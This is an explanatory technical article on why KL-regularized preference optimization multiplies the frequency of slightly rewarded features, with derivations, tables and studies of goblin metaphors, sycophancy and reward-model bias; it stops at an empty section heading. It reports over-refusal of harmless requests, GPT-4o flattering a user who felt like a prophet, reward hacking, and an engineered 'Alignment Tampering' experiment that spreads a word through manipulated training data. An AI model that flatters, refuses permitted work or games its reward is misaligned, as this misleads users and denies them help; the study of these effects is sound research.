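# Why preference optimization amplifies small rewarded features far beyond their reward share

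## What is preference optimization, and when has it amplified a feature?

In late 2025, the language models behind ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and this became more common over several model releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to the training of one optional personality, "Nerdy", in which a reward signal tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them.

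Preference optimization is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to give answers closer to the ones people prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. Developers use it because almost anyone can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a clear, tactful or useful one. A recurring side effect is that a feature people only slightly prefer, such as a word, a layout or a habit of agreeing with the user, can end up in a large part of what the tuned model writes.

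### From a pretrained model to a tuned one

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, so it treats a prompt as text to continue. It may respond to "How can I improve my sleep quality?", an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), with advice or with three more questions of the same kind. When Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with fragments about a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

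Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains this text-continuer to answer questions. Developers keep the same next-token training but use example questions with good answers, and usually count only the answer's tokens in the loss. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for the field, used about 10,000 examples; Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. The SFT model's answers to the sleep question vary because it draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Some answers are a plain sentence about regular bedtimes and caffeine, while others have headings and a bulleted list. A *policy* is a model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The SFT model normally serves as the *reference policy*, the frozen starting point against which developers measure later change.

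Next come the comparisons. People, or in many recent datasets other language models, see two answers to one prompt and choose between them. To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward r and sets

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these odds. If the difference is 1, the higher-reward answer wins 73% of the time. If it is 0.1, that answer wins 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 comparisons for this win rate to be two standard errors above 50%. InstructGPT's developers collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts, which is enough to detect a preference of that size if the feature behind it is common.

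A *reward model* learns these scores. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer, and training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the comparisons. Everything that swayed the judges has to go into that number. *Lecture 8* of the course accompanying Lambert's book lists helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among the things that go into it, and adds that preferences also shift with context and framing. If judges slightly preferred bulleted lists, the number can reflect that too.

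In the last stage the policy writes several answers to the sleep question, and the reward model gives each whole answer a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then computes each answer's *advantage*, which is how much better it scored than the average for the prompt, and changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. In the simpler algorithms every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the bullet points in a good answer become more likely along with the good advice.

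### The objective and its penalty

Left to itself, this loop would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including into text that no person would want. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts x from the training set and answers y that the policy produces, so this average changes as the policy changes. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the policy often writes answers that the reference policy would almost never write.

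β converts between the two. With β at 0.05, for instance, one nat of divergence (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) cancels 0.05 of reward, which is half the reward difference behind a 52.5% win rate. A smaller β means stronger optimization. Some developers set it to zero: Lambert reports that many versions of this code for training on reasoning problems, where a program can check the answer, switch the penalty off entirely.

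Several methods pursue this objective or a similar one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the classic choice for RLHF, trains a second network to predict the expected reward and clips each update so that no single step moves the policy far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that second network. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as normalizing rewards within a group of answers instead. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling, and trains the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Best-of-N leaves the model's parameters unchanged and returns the answer with the highest reward out of N samples.

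InstructGPT's training consisted of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning, in that order. Later recipes are longer and often repeat stages. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with reinforcement learning, then used the resulting model to generate much of a dataset of roughly 800,000 examples for another round of SFT. It then ran reinforcement learning again. A habit strengthened in one stage can thus appear in the training data for the next.

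### Measuring a feature's share of the reward

A *feature* here is any property that an answer either has or lacks, such as the word "goblin", a bulleted list, or agreement with the user. Its *base rate* p is the fraction of answers that have it before preference optimization. Its *reward gap* Δ is the difference in reward between an answer with the feature and an otherwise equal answer without it.

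Neither number alone tells how much the feature matters to the scores. For that, consider the spread of rewards among candidate answers to one prompt. Write each reward as r = u + ΔF, where F is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and u stands for everything else about the answer. F has variance p(1 − p). If F and u are independent, the variance of r splits cleanly into two parts, and the feature's part as a fraction of the whole is its *reward share*:

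reward share = p(1 − p)Δ² / Var(r).

Suppose a fifth of the SFT model's answers to the sleep question contain a bulleted list, lists have a reward gap of 0.1, and rewards for this prompt have a variance of 1. The reward share is then 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.16%. The other 99.84% of the variance comes from accuracy, tone, length and anything else that affects the reward.

The independence assumption matters a lot here. Answers with lists may also be longer or better organized, in which case the difference in average reward between answers with and without lists also includes the effects of length and organization. To isolate Δ, an experimenter has to add or remove the feature while keeping the rest of the answer fixed. OpenAI has published the usual direction of the reward gap for creature words but not its size, so outsiders cannot compute those words' reward share or determine from the goblin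 case alone how small a reward is enough to amplify a feature.

### Why odds and not percentage points

*Amplification* means a rise in a feature's frequency out of proportion to its reward share. Percentage points are a misleading measure of this rise near the ends of the scale. Going from 1% to 10% of answers and going from 50% to 59% are both nine-point rises, but the first makes the feature ten times as common, while a reader would probably not notice the second. Simple ratios are misleading for features that are already common, because a feature that starts at 50% can at most double, however strongly training favors it.

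Odds, p/(1 − p), have no upper limit. They rise elevenfold when a feature's frequency goes from 1% to 10%, but only by a factor of 1.44 when it goes from 50% to 59%. They rise elevenfold again from 90% to 99%, because answers *without* the feature become ten times rarer. In theory, if a feature is independent of the rest of the answer, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective multiplies the feature's odds by a factor that depends on Δ and β but not on the base rate. Odds therefore allow a fair comparison between a rare word and a common layout.

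If training took the bulleted lists from 20% of answers to 60%, their odds would rise sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.5, even though the feature's reward share is 0.16%. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of measures. Reward share depends on the square of the gap, so halving the gap quarters the share, which makes small gaps look even smaller. There is also no rule for how much a given share of variance should change the odds. "Out of proportion" refers to the ordinary expectation that a feature that hardly affects the score should hardly change, and the question is why training violates that expectation.

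### Amplification, mode collapse and over-optimization

Writers on RLHF often discuss amplification together with two other effects, and the three sometimes occur together. In *mode collapse*, the policy loses diversity and concentrates on a few answers when many would do. In *over-optimization*, the reward model's score keeps rising after the quality it was supposed to track has stopped improving and begun to decline.

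Lambert's list of common signs of over-optimization in early chat models includes stock phrases such as "As an AI language model..." and "Certainly!", hedging, excessive apology and flattery of the user. The label fits flattery. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful", and few people would call that a better answer. The label fits "Certainly!" less clearly, since an answer that opens with it may be just as accurate and useful as one that does not. Some 2023 models also needlessly refused requests, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, but these refusals are a weaker example of amplification than they seem. Lambert traces them in part to data guidelines and system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation), so they may reflect what developers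 deliberately rewarded rather than a slight advantage that grew.

To show over-optimization, researchers need a measure of quality separate from the reward they optimize, and a count of words or lists does not provide one. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of comparisons in two and built a reward model from each half, one for training and one for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test model. Since the test model is itself only an estimate of what people want, the result shows that the training model's score had become unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of how good the answers were.

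Diversity can also change independently of a feature's frequency. Policy entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In the list example, whether an answer contains a list contributes 0.50 nats of entropy at the base rate of 20% and 0.67 nats at 60%. If answers with lists are as varied in other respects as answers without them, the policy has become slightly more diverse. Even if every answer had a list, the loss would be half a nat, which is small compared with the entropy from the many choices of content and wording in an answer of several hundred words. Mode collapse can also settle on an answer whose features earned no extra reward.

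So a feature can become frequent even when answers stay varied and the reward model accurately reflects people's preferences. If people really do like lists slightly better, for example, each reader of a list is slightly better off. The goblins came close to this case. OpenAI recalls no failing evaluation or spiking training metric that revealed them, and describes a single "little goblin" in an answer as harmless, even charming. Users and staff were bothered by the repetition. The standard objective has no term for repetition across answers, because it averages the rewards of answers scored one at a time. A goblin gets the same score whether it is the reader's first or fiftieth.

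## How does a small reward advantage become a large share of outputs?

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in one feature, and they pick the answer with the feature 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap Δ is the logarithm of those odds, ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405. Suppose also that 5% of the reference policy's answers have the feature, the rest of the reward has a standard deviation of 1, and β is 0.1. The feature's reward share is then about 0.8%, but the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has the feature in 75% of its answers. This increase follows from the objective itself and doesn't require a flaw in the reward model or an accident in training.

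### The exponential tilt

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ].

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find the best π by rewriting this sum as a distance from a target distribution. The target is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective, and the reference probabilities cancel:

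objective = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. π* is an *exponential tilt* of the reference policy, obtained by multiplying each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1.

The amplification is exponential because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which an answer's probability rises. For the penalty to offset a larger reward advantage, that factor has to grow exponentially with the advantage. Each additional β of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by e, or about 2.7. With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 0.405 multiplies the relative probability by e about four times.

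When one compares two answers, Z drops out, and GX-Chen and colleagues obtain

log( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β.

They illustrate it with two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy and differ by 0.1 in reward. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, the better answer becomes e^100 times as likely as the other, a factor they give as 2.6 × 10^43. This is the ratio at the optimum. Training could neither produce it precisely nor detect it, because an answer that much rarer than the other would never turn up among the rollouts.

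GX-Chen and colleagues checked the tendency in a toy problem small enough to solve. They started with a uniform distribution over 100 tokens as the policy and trained it for 3,000 steps with 32 samples per step. With a small β, the policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. With a large β, it covered the good tokens better but also left more probability on the bad ones.

The formula also has a term for the answers' probabilities under the reference policy, and this term can favor a different answer than the reward term does. In another toy problem, one region of answers had a reward of 0.75, and a region that was less likely under the reference policy had a reward of 1. The formula gives the two regions equal target probabilities at β = 0.132. As predicted, the optimized policy favored the initially more likely region at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward region at β = 0.10. If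 two answers have the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as in the reference policy, at any β.

### From single answers to features

A feature belongs to a great many answers, so its new frequency is the sum of their tilted probabilities. Write the reward as r = u + ΔF again, with u for everything except the feature. The tilt multiplies the probability of an answer without the feature by exp(u/β), and that of an answer with it by exp(u/β) · exp(Δ/β). Adding up each group and dividing gives

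new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β) × M₁/M₀,

where M₁ is the average of exp(u/β) over the reference policy's answers with the feature, and M₀ is the same average over those without. If u is independent of the feature, M₁ equals M₀ and the rule becomes

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β).

In the 60:40 example, the raters' odds are 1.5, so exp(Δ/β) is 1.5 to the power 1/β. When β is 0.1, that is 1.5 to the tenth power, or 57.7. This raises the feature's odds from 0.053 (1:19) to 3.04, and its share of answers from 5% to 75%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same rule to trace a bias in raters' judgments through the reward model and into the policy.

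The same 60:40 preference gives very different frequencies at the optimum, depending on β and on the base rate:

| Base rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 7% | 37% | 97% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 29% | 75% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

As β falls along a row, a rare feature's share hardly changes at first, then the feature becomes common over a fairly narrow range of β. The feature that starts at 5% passes 50% at about β = 0.14. A developer who tried β = 0.5 and saw a rise from 5% to 11% could easily underestimate the effect of β = 0.1.

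The rule does not depend on the variance of the reward. If the rest of the reward had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the feature's reward share would drop from 0.8% to 0.008%, but the odds would still grow 58-fold. Reward share measures how well the feature's presence predicts a single answer's score. It predicts the score poorly in the example because a clear explanation without the feature easily outscores a muddled one with it. But the tilt acts on answers of every quality, and at each level of quality the version with the feature has a reward 0.405 higher. Quality varies in the same way among answers with and without the feature, so its effect cancels from the odds.

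This tilt is the main reason amplification can be so far out of proportion to reward share, but it describes the optimal policy. At β = 0.1, it would also push the policy toward answers whose other qualities are extremely rare in the reference policy, and a real run may stop far short of that.

### When the feature goes along with other qualities

Independence often fails: answers that agree with the user, for example, may also be warmer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general case. Their subject is sycophancy, by which they mean endorsing a belief that the user has expressed even though it is false, but the mathematics applies to any feature. They write β for the inverse of the quantity that has that name here. In the present notation, their first theorem is

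change in frequency = Cov( F, exp(r/β) ) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the reference policy's answers. The proof is short. Under the tilt the feature's frequency is the average of F · exp(r/β) divided by Z, and Z is itself the average of exp(r/β). Subtracting the base rate p leaves the covariance. Because F is either 0 or 1, the result can also take the form

change in frequency = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

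where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over answers with and without the feature. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ p(1 − p) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) / β.

When optimization is weak, comparing two average rewards is enough to estimate how a feature's share will change. In the 60:40 example with a base rate of 5%, this approximation predicts a rise of 1.9 percentage points at β = 1, close to the exact 2.3. At β = 0.1, it still gets the direction right but greatly underestimates the size, predicting a rise of 19 points when the exact figure is 70.

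A low base rate protects against amplification when optimization is weak, but much less when it is strong. Shapira and colleagues conclude from the factor p(1 − p) that there is almost nothing to amplify in a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, because it almost never agrees with a false belief and p(1 − p) is close to zero. This holds for weak optimization, but under strong optimization a feature in 1% of answers reaches 97% at β = 0.05 (first row of the table). Only a feature that the reference policy never produces is sure to stay absent, because multiplying zero by any factor leaves zero.

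A feature can also become more common without any reward of its own. The difference in average reward is Δ plus the difference in average u, so answers with the feature can score higher on average even when Δ is zero or negative. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, deliberately built such a case. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that when a prompt contained "can you", about half of its answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the other half were poor and did not. They then had GPT-4.1 rank answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the rankings. Between answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Even so, picking the best of 16 answers by the reward model's score raised the share of answers with "AI" from 20% to 60%.

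In a second version, the answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others. Best-of-16 selection still raised the share of answers containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%, a fourfold rise in its odds. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, that share did not rise.

In these runs the reward model had come to reward the word itself, so they do not quite isolate the effect of correlation. On matched pairs with similar content, the reward model in the main version gave answers with "AI" an average score of 5.84 and answers without it 5.23. Hahm and colleagues therefore repeated the selection with four reward models trained by other groups, all of which usually scored the matched answer *without* "AI" higher. The word again became more common. The gap Δ now favored answers without the word, but the better quality of the answers containing it outweighed that gap. The experiment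 establishes that a feature can spread through its correlation with quality, but the researchers engineered that correlation and leave open whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

Correlation can also make a feature more common under weak optimization but less common under strong optimization. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which every answer with the feature has a reward of 1, and the others have a reward of 0 except for a rare few with a reward above 1. If those rare answers make up 5% of the others and have a reward of 2, the answers without the feature have an average reward of only 0.1, so weak optimization favors the feature. But as β decreases, exp(r/β) grows fastest for the rare answers, and they eventually dominate their group's average of exp(r/β). Below about β = 0.34, the feature becomes less common than it was before training, and at β = 0.1 its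 odds are about a thousandth of their original value. Average rewards measured before training are informative, but when β is small, the top of each group's reward distribution matters more.

### The best-of-N version

Best-of-N selection has its own covariance formula. Let U be an answer's quantile, the fraction of the reference policy's answers whose reward is no higher. Setting ties aside, Shapira and colleagues show that

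change in frequency = N · Cov( F, U^(N−1) ).

An answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1), and any of the N samples can be the winner. The formula is exact for any N because best-of-N chooses its answers this way, whereas the tilt describes a policy that training can only approach.

The difference between a reward and a quantile matters for small advantages. A quantile depends only on rank, so a reward gap of 0.405 has less effect when the rest of the reward varies more between answers. If the rest of the reward in the 60:40 example follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises the feature from 5% to only about 9%, and best-of-1,000 to about 15%. A wider distribution makes the rise smaller still. The claim that reward share is irrelevant therefore applies to the KL-penalized optimum at a fixed β and not to best-of-N,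 where the rise depends on how much the rest of the reward varies.

### What raters must prefer for agreement to spread

The 60:40 example assumes that raters have the same slight preference in every pair. Real preferences vary, and Shapira and colleagues ask which summary of them determines the reward gap. They use mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They calculate the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer in each pair, then average them. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. A positive average means that weak optimization will increase agreement.

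Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement still wins 57% of the comparisons overall. But each very bad answer has log-odds of −9.2 against a correction, while each of the others has +0.405, so the average is −0.08 and the reward model favors correction. A few very bad cases in the comparison data can therefore offset a widespread mild bias, at least under weak optimization.

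When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, the average log-odds and the best-fitting rewards can even favor opposite features. The paper gives an example with four answers in which the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, while the best-fitting rewards favor correction by 0.07. It also proves that the two have the same sign once the average exceeds a bound that depends on how badly the model fits.

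To measure how often the gap is positive, the researchers used questions from SycophancyEval, a test set that adds a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In one type of prompt, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is...but I'm really not sure"). In another, the user challenges the model's first reply by asking if it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to put accuracy first, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This proportion was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier reply.

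They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model that had gone through SFT only. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one. The split and the selection used the same reward model, so part of this result was nearly guaranteed. The prediction could still have failed because the gap came from answers that one model wrote under explicit instructions, while the selection was among answers that another model wrote without them.

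The measured gap may partly reflect style. The instruction to support the user produces an encouraging tone as well as agreement, and the comparison did not control for length or sentiment. Reward models that give higher scores to confident, friendly prose would show a positive gap even if agreement had no effect on their scores. This doesn't matter for predicting how often the policy will agree, as long as tone and agreement keep occurring together, but it does matter for determining what raters favored.

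Shapira and colleagues also compared the SFT model with an existing PPO-trained version of it, which agreed with users' mistakes more often. This fits the theory, but comparing one pair of models cannot separate the effect of a reward for agreement from the other effects of PPO training.

### Testing the tilt in training runs

A stricter test would predict the outcome of reinforcement learning before running it. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) did this with robots instead of language models. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model scored each attempt from camera images. Successful attempts averaged 0.64, and attempts that opened the wrong drawer averaged 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures accomplished very little. Since success and opening the wrong drawer both scored above the overall average,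 both should become more common.

Over five training runs, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the researchers trained the same policy on the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

Luo and colleagues had worked out that explanation after seeing the result, so the second task is better evidence. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby, in three different arrangements. Its choice of cube depended mostly on the cube's position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the target, not between stacking the decoy and all other attempts. Before training, they predicted that the robot would learn to stack the decoy in only one arrangement. The rate of decoy stacking rose from 20% to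 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The explanation matched the direction of change in all nine such studies, seven of which had predictions made in advance.

They also compared predicted and measured sizes in a simplified setup, where the policy acted by choosing among 24 fixed noise sequences. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured change in wrong-object failures was 0.89. For each prediction, they set the strength of the tilt to match the gain in reward that training had reached, so the test shows how a given gain divides among outcomes but provides little evidence about how large the gain will be. The rewarded mistakes also had sizable advantages. Opening the wrong drawer, for example, scored 0.29 above the average attempt on a scale from 0 to 1. The results therefore support reweighting by reward as a description of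 real training more strongly than they support the large multiplications that the formula gives for tiny reward gaps in language models.

### What would a proportional result be?

If 75% is too much for a feature that raters prefer 60:40, there ought to be some frequency that would be about right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose one. They start with two answers that raters prefer 51:49. A policy that simply maximizes reward gives the first answer every time, and the 49% might as well not exist. They suggest instead that a policy should give each answer with the probability

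π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

which they call *preference matching*. With only two possible answers, a 51:49 preference yields a 51:49 mixture of outputs.

We can find an objective with this optimum by adding an unknown term R(π) to the reward and solving for it. At the maximum, r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. Preference matching requires log π to equal r plus a constant, so R(π) + πR′(π) must equal −log π plus a constant. The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The average of −log π over the policy's answers is the policy's entropy, so the objective is expected reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference policy.

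GX-Chen and colleagues give a more general formula that covers both preference matching and the usual method. With a KL penalty of weight β and an entropy bonus of weight η, the optimum is proportional to π_ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)). Setting β to 0 and η to 1 gives preference matching. A small entropy bonus amplifies reward differences just as a small KL penalty does, so adding entropy helps only if its weight is large enough.

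If every answer has a counterpart that differs only in the feature, preference matching produces the feature in 60% of answers, whatever its base rate. A feature that began at 5% would rise to 60%, not far below the 75% that looked excessive. The other natural standard, the KL-penalized optimum at β = 1, multiplies the reference policy's odds by the raters' odds once and gives 7%.

The better standard depends on the feature. Xiao and colleagues require matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference. If a question divides people 60:40, a policy that gives the majority's view 60% of the time represents them fairly. But if raters prefer an answer with a goblin in it 60:40, they are hardly asking for goblins in 60% of answers, and the 7% seems closer to what they meant. By either standard, a β far enough below 1 overshoots, because it amounts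 to counting the same preference many times.

*Preference collapse* has a different cause. Xiao and colleagues use the term for the extreme case in which the tuned model disregards a minority preference because the reference policy already gave one answer nearly all the probability. When they sampled pairs of answers from Meta's open model Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one answer in the pair almost all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1. Two answers can therefore differ enormously in probability even when features such as lists or agreement are common in both short and long answers, so the gap between them is weak evidence about how often a feature will appear.

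The reference policy is also hard to remove. A smaller model, OPT-1.3B, stopped writing readable text when trained with plain preference matching. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is per token, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty. An entropy bonus rewards variety of every kind, including nonsense, which makes up most possible strings of tokens. The working version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and applies a KL penalty to the rest.

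With that change, the tuned model's relative probabilities for pairs of answers moved closer to the reward model's preferences. The divergence between them fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. In the Llama comparison, perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and the average answer grew from 108 to 254 tokens, although no rater had asked for longer answers. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, even though the new term was meant to raise it.

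## Why does the KL penalty not prevent this?

The KL penalty grows with how far the policy's whole distribution of answers has moved from the reference policy, and making one small feature more common adds little to it. In the 60:40 example, the KL divergence is about 1.7 nats if the feature rises from 5% to 75% of answers, and about 3 nats if it rises from 5% to 100%.

### The price of one feature

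These figures come from splitting the divergence into parts. Let p be the feature's base rate and q its frequency under the new policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + D,

where D is the average divergence within the two groups of answers, those with the feature and those without it. If the policy shifts probability from one group to the other but keeps the relative probabilities inside each group, D is zero. The other two terms are therefore the lowest price at which any policy can reach the frequency q. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same expression for answers that pass or fail a check. As q approaches 1 the price approaches −ln p, which is ln 20 for a feature that starts at 5%. The ceiling rises slowly with rarity. A word that starts in one answer in a thousand costs at most 6.9 nats.

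At β = 0.1, a KL divergence of 1.7 nats gives a penalty of 0.17, while the extra answers with the feature add 0.28 to the average reward. Raising the share of answers with the feature from 75% to 100% would add another 0.13 to the penalty but only 0.10 to the reward, so the optimum is below 100%.

An answer's divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, a standard result that *Sparse but Critical* (2026) uses to analyze reasoning models. A divergence of 1.7 nats over a 300-token answer averages less than 0.006 nats per token, but often all of it comes from one token. For example, if a policy is more likely than the reference policy to start a bulleted list but then writes the list exactly as the reference policy would, the two differ only at the token that opens the list.

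For scale, best-of-16 selection moves the distribution by ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8 nats. The movement in full training runs varies. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained three sizes of the open model Pythia to write summaries. With a KL penalty, the largest trained stably while using only a small amount of KL, and they conclude that the amount a run uses depends on model size. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared runs with different penalty weights and found that the final reward did not rise steadily with KL, a sign of considerable noise between runs. Developers watch KL during training, but according to Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, they look for a very large value, which usually means a bug or a broken model. An extra nat or two from a spreading feature would hardly be noticeable.

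### From β to a KL budget

The feature competes with everything else that earns reward, so its frequency depends on how much total movement the penalty allows. Suppose the rest of the reward follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The exponential tilt then moves the whole distribution up by 1/β without changing its width. The divergence between two normal distributions of the same width is half the squared shift, so

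KL ≈ 1/(2β²),

plus the small price of the feature itself.

| KL from the rest of the reward | β | Feature's frequency | Price of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 nats | 1 | 7% | 0.005 nats |
| 2 nats | 0.5 | 11% | 0.03 nats |
| 10 nats | 0.22 | 24% | 0.2 nats |
| 50 nats | 0.1 | 75% | 1.7 nats |
| 200 nats | 0.05 | 99.4% | 2.9 nats |

In every row the feature accounts for less than 4% of the movement.

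A developer can also fix the budget and let β follow from it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) states the problem this way, as maximizing reward while keeping the KL below a limit. The solution is the same exponential tilt, with β replaced by whatever value uses up the limit. This brings reward share back into the picture. If the rest of the reward has standard deviation s and the budget is K nats, then

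rise in the feature's log-odds ≈ (Δ/s) · √(2K).

The spread of the other rewards therefore matters at a fixed budget, although it makes no difference at a fixed β. With s = 10, a budget of 50 nats corresponds to β = 1, and the feature reaches only 7%. But this protection is weaker than the reward share suggests, because making the share a hundred times smaller makes the rise only ten times smaller.

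The normal approximation is poor for strong optimization. A KL divergence of 50 nats would imply an average reward ten standard deviations above where it started, far beyond anything training could find. Real rewards also tend to have a maximum. Suppose the rest of the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is right 10% of the time. Making every answer correct adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of KL. At β = 0.1 the total KL is then about 4 nats instead of 52, yet the feature still reaches 75%, so a low KL does not rule out strong amplification. With heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme scores are much more common than in a normal distribution, the formula can fail because the average of exp(r/β) may be infinite.

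### What developers do in practice

The first work to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, controlled the KL budget directly. Lambert describes how it set a target KL and, after each update, raised β if the measured KL was too high or lowered it if the KL was too low, by at most 2%. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at about the same KL. Later practice moved to a small constant β, such as the 0.05 used in the open training library open-instruct.

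The same β can have different effects on different models. Dymetman calculates the β at which 90% of answers pass a check that gives a reward of 1. If 10% of the reference policy's answers pass, β must be 0.23, and if half pass, 0.45. He suggests choosing the target rate instead of fixing β, then working out β from a sample of the reference policy's answers. A developer can do this calculation for an unwanted feature only if they already suspect the feature and have measured its reward gap.

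Recipes without a KL term, already common for reasoning problems, are spreading to models that use tools. Lambert lists GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipes for Kimi K2 through K3, which have no reference policy. These recipes instead limit drift between the version of the model that wrote the rollouts and the version in training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain that dropping the penalty is appealing because it slows training and may not improve the result. They warn that dropping it is riskier when the reward comes from a trained model or a language model acting as judge than when a fixed rule checks the answer.

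With β at zero, the best policy in the 60:40 example has the feature in every answer, and how close a run gets to that policy depends on when training stops. Reinforcement learning does limit drift somewhat even without the penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues finding that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the starting model in KL. That tendency may protect skills the model already had, but a policy can stay close in KL and still constantly use a feature that adds little to it.

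### Reversing the direction of the divergence

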